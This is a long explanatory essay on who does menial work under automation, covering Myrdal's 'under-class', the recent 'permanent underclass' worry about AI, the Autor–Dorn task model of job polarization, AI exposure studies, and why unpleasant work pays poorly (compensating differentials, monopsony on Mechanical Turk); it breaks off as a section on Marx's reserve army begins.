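# Who does the menial work under automation: outsourcing, low pay and the making of an underclass

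## What do "menial work" and "underclass" mean here?

Menial work is low-status, low-paid work that needs little formal training and is often unpleasant. Cleaners, security guards, kitchen porters and parcel couriers do it, as do people who spend all day watching flagged videos and deciding which ones a website should take down. Machines have eliminated many jobs over the past two centuries, but menial work remains, and the AI industry now creates some of it. Economists and politicians disagree about why it persists, why it pays so badly, and whether the people who do it form a separate class, an underclass.

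Part of the disagreement comes from how people use these words. They confuse "menial" with "manual" and "routine", and the meaning of "underclass" has changed more than once since a Swedish economist introduced it to American debate in 1963.

### Menial, routine and manual

"Menial" describes a job's status, whereas economists who study automation use "routine" and "manual" to describe features of tasks that affect which machines could take them over.

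A routine task follows rules explicit enough for a conventional computer program or machine to carry out. Entering invoices in a company's books is routine because a programmer can write down every step: matching the invoice to an account, putting the sum in the right column and checking the total. Programmers did this decades ago. A manual task is a physical task that needs adaptation to people or surroundings, such as cleaning a hotel room. Every guest leaves a different mess, and the cleaner has to tell rubbish from belongings and work round an open suitcase. The job may feel as repetitive as factory work, but it isn't routine in this sense because nobody could reduce it to explicit rules. Manual tasks were therefore hard to automate in the past.

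Menial work is not the same as what economists call routine or manual work. Bookkeepers did routine work for respectable salaries. An electrician rewiring an old house does manual work, but the job takes years of training and pays well. Labelling images, such as by marking every cyclist in a street photograph, is menial but neither manual nor routine. The labeller handles nothing physical, and if explicit rules could find the cyclists, the customer would write a program instead of paying a labeller. Labelling is one kind of data work, which means labelling, checking, writing or filtering the material that developers use to train and test AI systems.

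A second group of terms concerns who employs the worker. Domestic outsourcing means paying another firm in the same country for work that a firm's own employees did or could do. When a hotel closes its housekeeping department and hires a cleaning company instead, the hotel is the lead firm, which uses the work and sets its price and terms. The cleaning company is the contractor, which employs the cleaners. Offshoring means moving work to people in another country. Much of the difference between hotel cleaning and AI data labelling arises because cleaning has to be done at the hotel, while labelling can be done abroad.

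In platform work, an online platform assigns, prices or supervises the work, usually task by task, and often nobody counts as the worker's employer. The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), in *notes on AI, labor, and China*, describes couriers for the Chinese delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me who race up stairs to deliver lunches, at some risk to themselves, for about $14 a day. Work is precarious when the worker cannot count on its hours, income or continuation. Low pay and precariousness often occur together, but a job can have one without the other. A contractor's cleaner may be low-paid but have had the same shift for ten years, while a well-paid consultant may not know whether they will have work next month.

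### Myrdal's "under-class"

In *Challenge to Affluence* (1963), Gunnar Myrdal used "under-class" to mean the people and families at the bottom of society who were becoming unemployed and then gradually unemployable or underemployed, while opportunity widened for nearly everyone above them. One chapter appeared in a Mexican university magazine as *Desempleo y pobreza en los Estados Unidos* ("Unemployment and poverty in the United States"). In a footnote there, Myrdal remarks that English does not seem to have the word, and he attributes this to ideology, since most Americans told pollsters that they were middle class.

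Myrdal's explanation begins with the self-made man. Once secondary schooling became common and businesses grew into large organisations, a boy without a diploma could no longer expect to work his way up to running one. This did little harm beyond closing off a few grand careers, because there were still plenty of positions lower down. But the demand for schooling then spread to the middle positions and the lower ranks of industry and commerce. By the early 1960s it had reached the unskilled and many of the skilled, just as automation was making their labour superfluous, and there were no lower positions left for them to take. Myrdal thought it had become almost as hard for such people to find and keep a good job as it had once been for a bootblack to become a company president.

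In *READING*, a newsletter post on the book, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) writes that technology was changing which kinds of workers were in demand as well as how many. Farms and factories needed fewer unskilled workers and fewer workers with traditional crafts, and more people with education. Large firms also favoured the educated by relying on credentials, tests and interviews. The educated could therefore be working overtime while the uneducated stayed jobless for years, and a general economic recovery would not close the gap between them.

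On Myrdal's account, unemployment turned into unemployability through a vicious circle. Jobless families lived in slums, where the schools were bad. Parents became apathetic and took their children out of school whenever some dead-end job turned up, and the children reached adulthood as poorly equipped as their parents, so the class line became in practice a caste line. Trade unions unintentionally made this worse. Automation moved fastest in unionised industries, and unions there protected their members' jobs even when that meant employers hired nobody new. The poor themselves were unorganised and mostly silent, so neither political party had much reason to do anything for them between elections.

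Myrdal defined the underclass by its place in the labour market, with no reference to race or conduct, although Black workers were more than twice as likely as white workers to be unemployed. Poverty was a much wider category than the underclass. Myrdal put the number of poor Americans in 1960 at 38 million, more than a fifth of the population, counting families with less than $4,000 a year and single people with less than $2,000.

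He used Sweden as proof that machines alone did not produce this result. In DeLong's summary, Swedish firms automated because full employment made workers hard to find, whereas in America automation added to a pool of people nobody was hiring. The Swedish state retrained workers, subsidised their moves to places with jobs and supported lagging regions, treating spending on the unemployed as an investment in getting them into other work. Productivity and wages rose together, and no large group was permanently excluded. If the comparison is fair, whether automation creates an underclass depends on how a country handles displaced workers. But Sweden's economy was small, heavily unionised and very different from America's, so the comparison shows that the Swedish outcome was possible, but not whether America could have copied it.

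The book was a poor forecast. American growth in the following decade was among the strongest in modern history, as DeLong points out, and unemployment fell sharply. Myrdal had anticipated the objection. During the Depression, investigators had also found a large share of the jobless becoming "unemployable", yet nearly all of them disappeared from the unemployment statistics once wartime demand revived. He doubted that this would happen again, because new demand would now be for educated workers. The 1960s suggest that to a considerable extent it did. Unemployability seems to depend more on a slack labour market than on the people themselves. Still, a falling unemployment rate doesn't measure the quality of the jobs people found.

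By the 1980s many American writers had come to use "underclass" for a pattern of behaviour: crime, drug use and long spells on welfare. According to an article in the magazine Dissent, once the working poor, the unemployed and the disabled are excluded, the people who remain are those whose conduct some observers blame for their troubles. That category leaves out office cleaners by definition, so it can't help explain why they are poor.

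### The "permanent underclass" of Silicon Valley

In 2025 and 2026 the term "underclass" returned as "permanent underclass". Sun wrote a long essay for the New York Times about the fear of a permanent underclass among people who build AI, after more than 50 interviews with researchers, economists and policy specialists. She also told the New Yorker, for its own piece on the phrase, that many tech workers could not find a normal salary while a few others in the industry received unprecedented sums. Moneywise repeated her remarks.

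Sun gave the fullest account of the idea in an interview with the academic Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* (2026). The idea is that owners of capital will one day rent machines that do everything a person can do, better and at lower cost. Workers will then have nothing left to sell, and people will be stuck in the class they are already in.

The argument holds only if machines become better and cheaper than people at practically all work, including physical work, and if the income from the machines goes to their owners, with little reaching anyone else through taxes or welfare. It also assumes that a person who has no stake when wages collapse can never buy one, because wages are how most people without wealth come to own anything. This last assumption explains the urgency in San Francisco. Sun told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people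 in AI widely believe that anyone without equity in a leading AI company will lose all economic leverage, as will their children.

It is hard to say how many of them mean it. Sun called the phrase a meme and a hyperbole, and did not think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believed it. But she took seriously that nearly everyone she knew in the industry expected AI to increase inequality by default, and that young engineers were choosing jobs to "escape". She forecast a milder outcome, with about 50 percent confidence: layoffs and hiring freezes in some office occupations and a drift towards care work, gig work and informal jobs, but no general collapse of employment. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, a reply to her essay, flatly denied that a permanent underclass was coming and criticised the remedies that believers favour.

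Most economists also doubt the extreme version. The best evidence is a survey of 69 economists, along with AI specialists, proven forecasters and members of the public, reported by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. If this happened, the median economist expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI accounting for roughly half of the drop, or some 10 million jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons for expecting growth to stay near its trend. Electricity and the personal computer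 took decades to raise productivity, human labour remains a bottleneck in many sectors, and power plants and data centres take years to build.

These answers date from between October 2025 and February 2026, and AI has advanced a good deal since, so the 14 percent figure is the least reliable. The forecasts for the rapid scenario hold up better because they already assume fast progress in AI. They are still very uncertain, and the economists' 80 percent range for labor force participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 percent. Employment is also only half of the worry. The economists doubted that there would be mass exclusion from work, but they expected the gains to go to the top, with the richest tenth of households holding 80 percent of American wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

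Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and comparatively little about how soon it would arrive. This contradicts a common explanation of the quarrel between AI researchers and economists, which is that the researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) and the economists do not. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide spread of growth forecasts largely to that difference. Economists who doubt the extreme case can still be worried about AI. In July 2026 hundreds of economists called for immediate action on its economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

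### Working, excluded, structural

Sun told Truex that workers in the permanent underclass would live on welfare at best and do extremely menial physical labour at worst. These are different fates, because people who do menial labour are still needed by someone. The same ambiguity about what "underclass" means runs through the whole subject.

A working underclass consists of people stuck in badly paid, insecure work that others depend on. One example in Sun's notes is the thousands of service workers who travel into San Francisco every day to make salads and clean offices for highly paid tech workers. An excluded underclass consists of people whose labour is not in lasting demand. DeLong's example is South Africa, where more than 30 percent of the labour force is unemployed and a rich, modern core of finance, business services and formal industry can run without most of the population.

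If everyone in the group stayed at home tomorrow, San Francisco's bins would overflow by the end of the week, but most employers in the South African case would notice nothing. The cleaners have some bargaining power, even if they can't easily use it, and a higher minimum wage might help them. People no employer wants have no such power, and a minimum wage doesn't help them; they need an income from elsewhere or a way into work. The two conditions also need different explanations, and for the cleaners we need to explain why necessary work pays so little.

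Myrdal grouped people shut out of work with people doing bad work. His "underemployed" included most of the farm population and people in the cities with badly paid, often casual jobs, who were working. DeLong explains why Myrdal combined them. People with no place in the productive core compete with one another for odd jobs and push their own wages down. People excluded from good jobs can therefore end up doing the bad ones, and the same person may go from being shut out of work to doing a bad job and back within a year.

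Calling a working underclass structural means claiming that its positions exist no matter who fills them. Suppose that every night cleaner in an office tower takes evening classes, qualifies as a nurse and leaves. Each of them is better off, but the tower still needs cleaning, so the contractor hires replacements on the same terms and the number of badly paid cleaners stays the same. The claim can therefore be true even if many individuals move on to better jobs. It would be wrong if the departures forced the contractor to pay properly, or if the work disappeared when the cleaners left.

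China is a rough example of how education can change people without removing the positions that need filling. From 1999 the government greatly expanded college enrolment, and Sun reports that the country now has too many young graduates for its office jobs and too few factory workers. Many graduates would rather be unemployed than take the factory jobs. Sun also mentions other causes of youth unemployment, including weak household spending and policies that favour state-linked firms, so the case is only suggestive.

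Economists use "structural" in another sense. Structural unemployment, the kind that worried Myrdal, is a mismatch between the skills people have and the skills employers want, and the obvious remedy is training. If menial positions themselves are structural, training changes who holds them but not how many there are or how much they pay.

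## Why does automation leave so much menial work to people?

A job disappears only when machines take over enough of its tasks, and people are left with the tasks that the machines of the time can't do cheaply. From about 1980, computers could do routine tasks cheaply. Most of those tasks were done by clerks and factory operatives in the middle of the pay scale, and few by cleaners and security guards near the bottom.

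### How computers moved people into service work

An insurance office in 1980 might employ a clerk to copy figures from claim forms and calculate payments, a manager to settle disputed claims, and a cleaner to empty the bins. When the firm buys computers, they do the clerk's sums for less money every year. The manager gets better figures sooner and can settle more claims in a day, so an hour of the manager's time is worth more. The cleaner's work doesn't change. Economists call the manager's tasks abstract, which means solving problems, coordinating people and coming up with ideas. Computers replaced routine tasks, raised the value of abstract ones and left manual ones to people.

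This explains why the cleaner still has a job, but not why a country might end up with more cleaners. For that to happen, clerks replaced by computers have to find other work, and for someone without a degree, much of the work that computers can't do is manual. People also have to want the extra cleaning, haircuts and restaurant meals that former clerks and factory workers could supply.

The economists Autor and Dorn (2012), in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs*, built these steps into a model with two sectors. "Services" means in-person work such as cutting hair and serving food. "Goods" means everything else, including banking and universities. With G for the output of goods and S for the output of services, the two equations are:

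G = Lₐ^(1−β) × [(αᵣLᵣ)^μ + (αₖK)^μ]^(β/μ)

S = αₛLₘ

Lₐ, Lᵣ and Lₘ are the amounts of abstract, routine and manual labour, and K is the amount of computer capital. Each α measures how efficient an input is. β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of routine work in making goods, whether people or computers do it. Abstract work has weight 1−β. μ, also between 0 and 1, measures how easily computers replace routine workers.

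The expression in square brackets adds routine workers and computers together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Abstract labour multiplies the whole bracket, so a manager becomes more productive as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them. The second equation has no K because computers don't help people do manual work such as mopping floors.

Highly skilled workers in the model do only abstract work. Low-skilled workers are all equally good at manual tasks but differ at routine ones, and each takes whichever job pays more. Suppose service work pays $12 an hour and routine work pays $10 for an average worker's hourly output. A clerk who is 50% more productive than average earns $15 and stays in the office. If cheaper computers push the $10 down to $7, the same clerk would earn only $10.50 there and would do better waiting tables. As pay for routine work falls, the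 least productive clerks are the first to leave.

Whether low-skilled labour goes on flowing into services depends on the buyers. Autor and Dorn's condition is:

1/σ > (β − μ)/β

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution in consumption, which measures how readily people buy more goods and fewer services when goods become relatively cheaper. The matching elasticity in production, σᵣ = 1/(1−μ), measures how readily firms replace routine workers with computers. If β is 1, the condition reduces to σᵣ > σ, meaning that firms substitute computers for routine workers more readily than households substitute goods for services. When that holds, cheap computers make goods cheap, but people don't give up services such as haircuts to buy more goods. They spend some of their savings on services, and service firms hire. If the inequality were reversed, low-skilled workers would end up in the goods sector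 instead.

In the model, if σ is 1 or less, wages for manual work eventually grow at least as fast as wages for abstract work, because people still want services that can't be automated, such as haircuts. So the growth of service work does not by itself explain why that work is badly paid.

### What happened between 1980 and 2005

American employment in these years grew at the top and the bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle, a pattern economists call job polarization. Autor and Dorn used census data to calculate each group's share of all hours worked.

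| Occupations | Share of hours, 1980 | Share of hours, 2005 | Real hourly wage growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals, technicians, finance, public safety | 31.6% | 40.9% | 12.5% |
| Clerical work and retail sales | 22.2% | 20.4% | 7.3% |
| Transport, construction, repair, mining, farming | 21.6% | 18.2% | 0.9% |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 9.9% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Production and craft | 4.8% | 3.0% | −1.2% |
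| Service occupations | 9.9% | 12.9% | 6.4% |

Service occupations include cleaners, guards, kitchen staff, home health aides, childcare workers and hairdressers. Their share of employment had been flat or falling for thirty years before 1980. It then rose from 12.9 to 19.8 percent among people with no more than a high school education. But much menial work lies outside this group, and low-skilled jobs outside the services kept shrinking in every decade. In the 1980s they shrank faster than service work grew, so low-skilled work as a whole fell as a share of hours worked. Automation therefore changed which menial jobs people did in that decade, and began adding to the total share only in the 1990s.

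Clerical workers' wages rose while their jobs disappeared, which seems to conflict with the theory. Autor and Dorn attribute the rise to a change in the job itself. In 1976 the government's guide to occupations described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties, but by 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

A national trend could have many causes, so Autor and Dorn compared 722 commuting zones in the mainland United States, which are clusters of counties within which people travel to work. They used official job descriptions from 1977 to score each occupation by how much routine work it involved relative to manual and abstract work, and counted the top third as routine-intensive. If the theory is right, zones with many such jobs in 1980 should have bought more computers, lost more routine jobs and gained more service jobs.

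All three things happened. A zone at the 80th percentile, where 36.5 percent of jobs were routine-intensive, lost routine jobs faster than one at the 20th, where 29.4 percent were. The difference was 1.8 percentage points of employment per decade. In a zone with an average routine share, the fitted line predicts that service work's share of non-college employment rose by 7.7 points over the 25 years. It predicts a rise about 2.4 points larger in the 80th-percentile zone than in the 20th. (Autor and Dorn print 3.2, but their coefficient of 0.336 multiplied by a difference of 0.07 gives 2.4.) After they controlled for immigration, education, unemployment, manufacturing, age, women's employment and the minimum wage, the gap was about 0.8 points per decade, compared with average growth of 2.9 points.

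Autor and Dorn also predicted each zone's routine share from the industries it had in 1950, long before desktop computers, and the effect came out somewhat larger. They did this to rule out the possibility that a temporary boom had filled a zone's factories in the starting year and that the later move into services was only the end of the boom. The timing is also consistent with computers being the cause. In the 1950s and 1960s, service jobs grew more slowly in zones with more routine work. The relationship turned clearly positive only in the 1980s, when computing power was getting cheaper much faster.

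This is good evidence that computers moved people into service work, but they explain a modest part of the growth in service jobs. The routine share alone accounts for about a quarter of the variation between zones, and most of the growth happened in routine-heavy and routine-light places alike.

### Buying other people's time

The theory only works if someone buys the extra services. Some buyers are ordinary households that eat out more as goods get cheaper. Others now earn so much an hour that doing their own housework seems a waste of time.

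Suppose a consultant keeps $40 from an hour's work after tax and hires a cleaner at $18 an hour. If the flat takes three hours to clean, the consultant pays $54, earns $120 by working those three hours, and ends up $66 better off than if they had cleaned it themselves. If the cleaner charges $30 an hour, the gain falls to $30, and at $40 there is none. The gain also shrinks if the consultant's pay falls towards the cleaner's. A professional cleaner may be faster, which would leave some gain even at equal wages, and a person who hates cleaning may pay anyway. A salaried employee who can't sell an extra hour has to decide what a free afternoon is worth to them. Still, in most homes the decision to hire a cleaner depends mainly on the gap between the two hourly rates.

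In *Critique of Economic Reason* (1989), the philosopher André Gorz argued against hiring people to do chores that their employers could do just as quickly. When a factory makes shirts, it uses far less labour than households would need to sew their own, so everyone can have more shirts or more free time. But when a cleaner spends three hours on a flat that the owner could have cleaned in three hours, the drudgery moves from one person to another and no labour is saved. Gorz thought that such jobs could multiply only if some people earned much more than others. In his view, automation was reducing the amount of work the economy needed, but instead of shortening everyone's hours, rich countries were letting a well-paid elite keep the jobs and buy everyone else's time, which was creating a new class of servants.

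Economists usually reply that both sides agree to the deal because both gain. If the cleaner's next best option pays $12 an hour, a job at $18 leaves them $6 an hour better off, and abolishing it would take that away. This is true, and Gorz's argument gives no reason to forbid anyone to hire a cleaner. But of the total gain of $28 an hour, the consultant gets $22 and the cleaner $6, and the cleaner accepts because the alternative pays $12. Gorz was asking why that alternative is so poor, which the economists' reply doesn't explain. His argument also doesn't cover all menial work. An office tower needs cleaning however equal wages are, and a frail person who needs help with washing can't do it themselves.

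Researchers disagree about how much of the growth in service work comes from high earners' spending. Autor and Dorn tested two versions of the idea, that the rich have more to spend and that educated people work longer hours and pay others to do their housework. They found little evidence that either explained why service work grew more in some commuting zones than in others. Service work grew faster where more residents had been to college, as the idea predicts. Contrary to the idea, it grew more slowly where more women already had jobs, although it did rise where women's employment was rising. Comparing places can also miss a cause that affects them all equally, as higher top salaries may well have done.

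Francesca Mazzolari and Giuseppe Ragusa give a more favourable answer in *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets* (2013). Skilled workers spend a larger share of their budgets on services that replace housework, and they estimate that this demand could explain about a third of the growth in low-skilled service employment among people without a college education in the 1990s.

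For domestic service, the link with inequality is fairly clear. Ruth Milkman, Ellen Reese and Benita Roth (1998), in *The Macrosociology of Paid Domestic Labor*, compared the hundred largest American metropolitan areas and found that a bigger share of working women were domestic workers where incomes were more unequal. Countries differ in the same way. Brazil, where income gaps are very wide, has a far larger share of its workforce in domestic service than Sweden does. But Sweden also has public childcare and elder care, which replace some of the work a Brazilian family hires a maid to do, so inequality doesn't explain the whole difference.

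### The end of polarization

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) extended the figures in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* and found that polarization, the pattern the task model was built to explain, weakened after 2010 and ended around 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, the shares of American employment in low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about 2 percentage points, and the share in high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than 4.

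Low-paid service work stopped growing even earlier. Deming and his co-authors found that growth ended in the early 2010s in health support, protective services, food, cleaning and personal care. Restaurants and personal care then lost many jobs in the pandemic and had recovered only some of them by 2024. Apart from health support, employment in these occupations is now about the same as it was twenty years ago.

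Machines still could not clean hotel rooms. Deming and colleagues think the more immediate cause was that low-paid workers became scarce and their wages rose. That fits the example of the consultant and the cleaner, since a household that would pay a cleaner $18 may decide not to hire one at $25. The shortage and higher wages may also have led some employers to automate, as supermarkets did with self-service checkouts.

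Retail shows that menial work can shift from one job to another even when the total doesn't grow. Between 2013 and 2023 the American economy added more than 19 million jobs but lost 850,000 in retail sales. Deming and his co-authors attribute the loss largely to online shopping becoming more efficient. Online shopping also created jobs for van drivers and for warehouse workers who stock shelves and fill orders. Customers who used to deal with shop assistants now rely on these workers, whom they may never speak to.

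Polarization described the effects of one technology over about three decades, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a law of automation. Its end doesn't mean that menial work is disappearing. Millions of people still do it, and employment in jobs such as cleaning can stop growing and still remain large.

### AI starts with the screen

Machine learning infers patterns from examples, so nobody has to explain how to draft a contract or debug a program before a machine can do it. Being hard to put into rules therefore no longer protects work from automation, and whether the work happens on a screen now matters more.

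Researchers use exposure scores to measure how much of a job a language model could speed up. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes a widely used score, which counts a task in full if a model could at least halve the time it takes, and as half if the model would need extra software to do so. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of American job postings, dishwashers have an average exposure of 0.041 and refuse collectors 0.035, while one group of social scientists has 0.739. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) gives a similar ranking for Europe, with computing specialists at the top, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals, and refuse workers and kitchen assistants at the bottom. These scores don't measure what employers have done with the models, and they go out of date as the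 models improve.

In Autor and Dorn's equation, computers could replace routine labour (Lᵣ) but only assist abstract labour (Lₐ). If AI can replace abstract labour as well, the people who used to gain from automation may start looking for other work, and manual jobs are among the ones left, at least until robots can do them. The cleaner would then face more competition for cleaning jobs and could also lose customers, because a consultant whose pay has fallen from $40 an hour to $25 has much less reason to hire anyone at $18. But cheap legal advice and cheap software would leave other households with more to spend, just as cheap goods did. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

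### Are office workers moving into manual jobs?

American office employment has weakened. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, some 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–19 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, and little of it to layoffs.

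The two numbers together can't show that would-be office workers are now stacking shelves. They are job totals, which don't track individual workers, and "the rest of the economy" includes nurses and electricians as well as cleaners. The 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic's hiring boom may explain some of the gap.

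Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of employees up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022, while it had grown by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the rest. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

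Growth in the less exposed jobs would fit with young people turning to manual work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't track where the young people who weren't hired went. Their sample covers only full-time workers and has too few restaurants, hotels and shops, where many of them would work. AI may also not be the reason fewer were hired. Meng and Chen found that young people's employment in exposed industries also fell behind after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, by about as much as it has now. But older workers in those industries lost jobs after those recessions too, which they haven't clearly done this time.

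Studies of individual workers and graduates find downward moves, though not specifically into menial jobs. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, scored college majors by the AI exposure of the jobs that their graduates usually took. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Those sectors could include schools and charities as well as restaurants. Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, followed workers leaving declining occupations with high AI exposure. Nearly 70 percent moved sideways or down, and they were 5.2 times as likely to enter another declining occupation as a growing one.

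Some people choose physical work. Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, reports on people leaving offices for teaching, health care and the trades. These are mostly skilled jobs that take time and often a licence to enter. The consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimate that roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential and that only about one in seven workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining. They also expect more than 70 percent of the shrinking employment to be in the lower-paid 40 percent of jobs, mainly in office support, shops and transport. If this projection is right, the people who lose their jobs will more often be receptionists and data-entry clerks than lawyers. These workers have less money for retraining than lawyers do and are already much closer to menial work.

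If large numbers of graduates were ending up in such work, it would probably show in the share of graduates whose jobs don't require a degree. That share has risen slightly over the past three years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, but is still lower than in 2017, before the current generation of AI existed.

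## Why is unpleasant work not better paid?

An employer with a job that nobody likes should have to pay more to fill it. Adam Smith used this idea in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) to explain why wages differ between trades. Smith observed that a blacksmith seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a coal miner did in eight, because the miner's work was dirtier, more dangerous and underground. The public executioner had the most detested job of all and, for the amount of work involved, earned more than any ordinary tradesman. Economists now call this extra pay a compensating differential, the amount that makes a worker indifferent between a nastier job and a more pleasant one.

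John Stuart Mill thought Smith had the facts backwards. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill wrote that the most exhausting and repulsive jobs almost always paid worst, because they were "performed by those who have no choice". Anyone who could get other work took it, which left the worst jobs to people other employers had turned away.

### How both can be right

Suppose a slaughterhouse needs a few people to clean its killing floor. Cleaning offices pays $15 an hour and bookkeeping pays $30, and anyone would want another $3 an hour to put up with the blood. An office cleaner would therefore switch for $18 and a bookkeeper for $33. There are plenty of office cleaners, so the slaughterhouse offers $18.

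The slaughterhouse cleaner now earns $3 more than an office cleaner, as Smith would expect, but $12 less than the bookkeeper, who works in a warm, dry room, which is the pattern Mill saw. The $3 premium is for taking the less pleasant of two jobs open to the same person, and it is much smaller than the $12 gap between people with different alternatives.

If every cleaner could become a bookkeeper next week at no cost, bookkeeping would pay less than $30 an hour because there would be so many new bookkeepers. The slaughterhouse would have to pay $3 more than bookkeeping, so the most unpleasant of the three jobs would pay the most. If instead the office jobs disappeared and cleaners could get only odd jobs at $9 an hour, the slaughterhouse could fill its posts at $12. That is a third less than it pays now, although the work would be just as unpleasant and would still carry a $3 premium.

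Smith's rule applied where people were perfectly free to choose and change their occupation at will. Mill accepted that if there were fewer workers than jobs, nobody would do disliked work for less than ordinary wages. But he thought the England of his day had too many workers, so people counted any job offer as a favour. They therefore disagreed largely about how many people had a real choice. Later theories of dual labour markets, which divide jobs into good and bad ones with little movement between them, start from the same question.

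Smith's premium is easiest to see among people who have choices. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023), a study of American wages before and after the pandemic, cites surveys in which workers valued the option of working from home at about 8 percent of their pay. Employers offered it partly to avoid larger pay rises. Well-paid office workers could in effect trade some of their wages for comfort. Because people with good alternatives tend to do this, pay and comfort often go together across the workforce, even though each worker may face a trade-off between them.

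The slaughterhouse pays $18 because office cleaning pays $15, but that doesn't explain why office cleaning pays so little. One explanation is that the cleaners' work isn't worth more to anyone. Two others allow that it may be worth much more.

### When workers don't leave over a small difference in pay

An employer can pay workers less than their output is worth and still keep most of them, because workers don't move at once to any firm that pays slightly more. Economists call this monopsony power. A cleaner may stay in a worse-paid job because it is near home or the shift ends before school does, or may never hear of the better one. If workers did move at once, competition between firms would push each wage up to the value of what the worker adds.

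How much less depends on e, the elasticity of labour supply to the firm. This is the percentage by which the firm's workforce grows when it raises its wage by 1 percent. If V is the value of an extra worker's output, a firm that maximises its profit pays the wage

w = V × e/(1 + e)

Suppose a firm employs 100 cleaners at $16 an hour, and e is 4. To attract a 101st cleaner, it has to raise the wage by a quarter of 1 percent, or 4 cents. It pays everyone the same rate, so the extra cleaner costs $16.04 an hour plus 4 cents for each of the other 100, or about $20. If an extra cleaner brings in $20 an hour, the firm has no reason to hire more people or to pay more than $16, which is four fifths of $20.

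If e is 1, the firm has to raise the wage by 1 percent to get one more cleaner. At $10 an hour, the new cleaner costs $10.10 plus an extra 10 cents for each of the others, again about $20 in total. The firm therefore stops raising the wage at $10, half of what the cleaner's work is worth. The markdown, the gap between that value and the wage, is $10 instead of $4, although the cleaners are just as productive.

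Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where customers, called requesters, post small tasks that pay a few cents each. Workers can switch requesters within seconds, so one might expect requesters to have almost no monopsony power, which is an employer's power over wages. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues tested this in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) by reanalysing five experiments in which requesters had varied the pay at random. Most of the original experimenters had been studying something else and hadn't noticed that their results measured this power.

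In one experiment, the requesters recruited 1,800 people through a simple task and split them into three groups of 600. They offered each group the same job, judging whether an Amazon review was positive or negative, at a different rate of pay, and hid the other groups' rates. At 3 cents, 357 people accepted, compared with 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents, so raising the pay by two thirds attracted only 4 percent more workers. In another experiment, the job was to think of uses for a brick. 69 percent of people agreed to do it for 25 cents, and 52 percent agreed to do it for nothing.

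The average elasticity e across the five experiments, with more weight on the more precise ones, was 0.14. At that elasticity, a requester who halved the pay would lose only about 9 percent of the workers, and the formula gives a wage of 12 percent of the value of the work. Dube and colleagues use a version that separates how pay attracts workers from how it keeps them, and they calculate that workers get less than 20 percent of what they produce.

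That last figure is an inference, since nobody measured what the tasks were worth, and it holds only if requesters use all the power they have. The sums in the experiments were also tiny, and someone who ignores 2 cents might well leave a job over $2 an hour. However, the response was about as weak in an experiment that compared 50 cents with $1.50, although its 600 participants were too few for a precise estimate. Dube and colleagues also examined more than 600,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017, and found that better-paid batches filled only slightly faster, which implied an e of about 0.08.

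The likely reason is that choosing well on the site is hard, even though switching is easy. Workers couldn't sort tasks by hourly pay, and they often couldn't tell how long a task would take or whether the requester would approve the payment. They also differed in which tasks they found tolerable. The 0.14 figure is direct evidence about one kind of data work, and it would be wrong to apply it to office cleaners, who have more reason to care about a pay difference that will last for years.

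The formula does not include how unpleasant the work is. Monopsony power lowers an electrician's pay as much as a cleaner's if both find it equally hard to leave, so it explains the low pay of menial work in particular only if menial workers find it harder to leave. It also explains how two firms can pay different wages for identical work, which matters when a cleaning job moves from one firm to another.

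### Marx's reserve army

A single employer's power may matter less than the number of people looking for work. Mill blamed the surplus of workers mainly on population growth. Karl Marx argued in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) that employers themselves kept producing this surplus.

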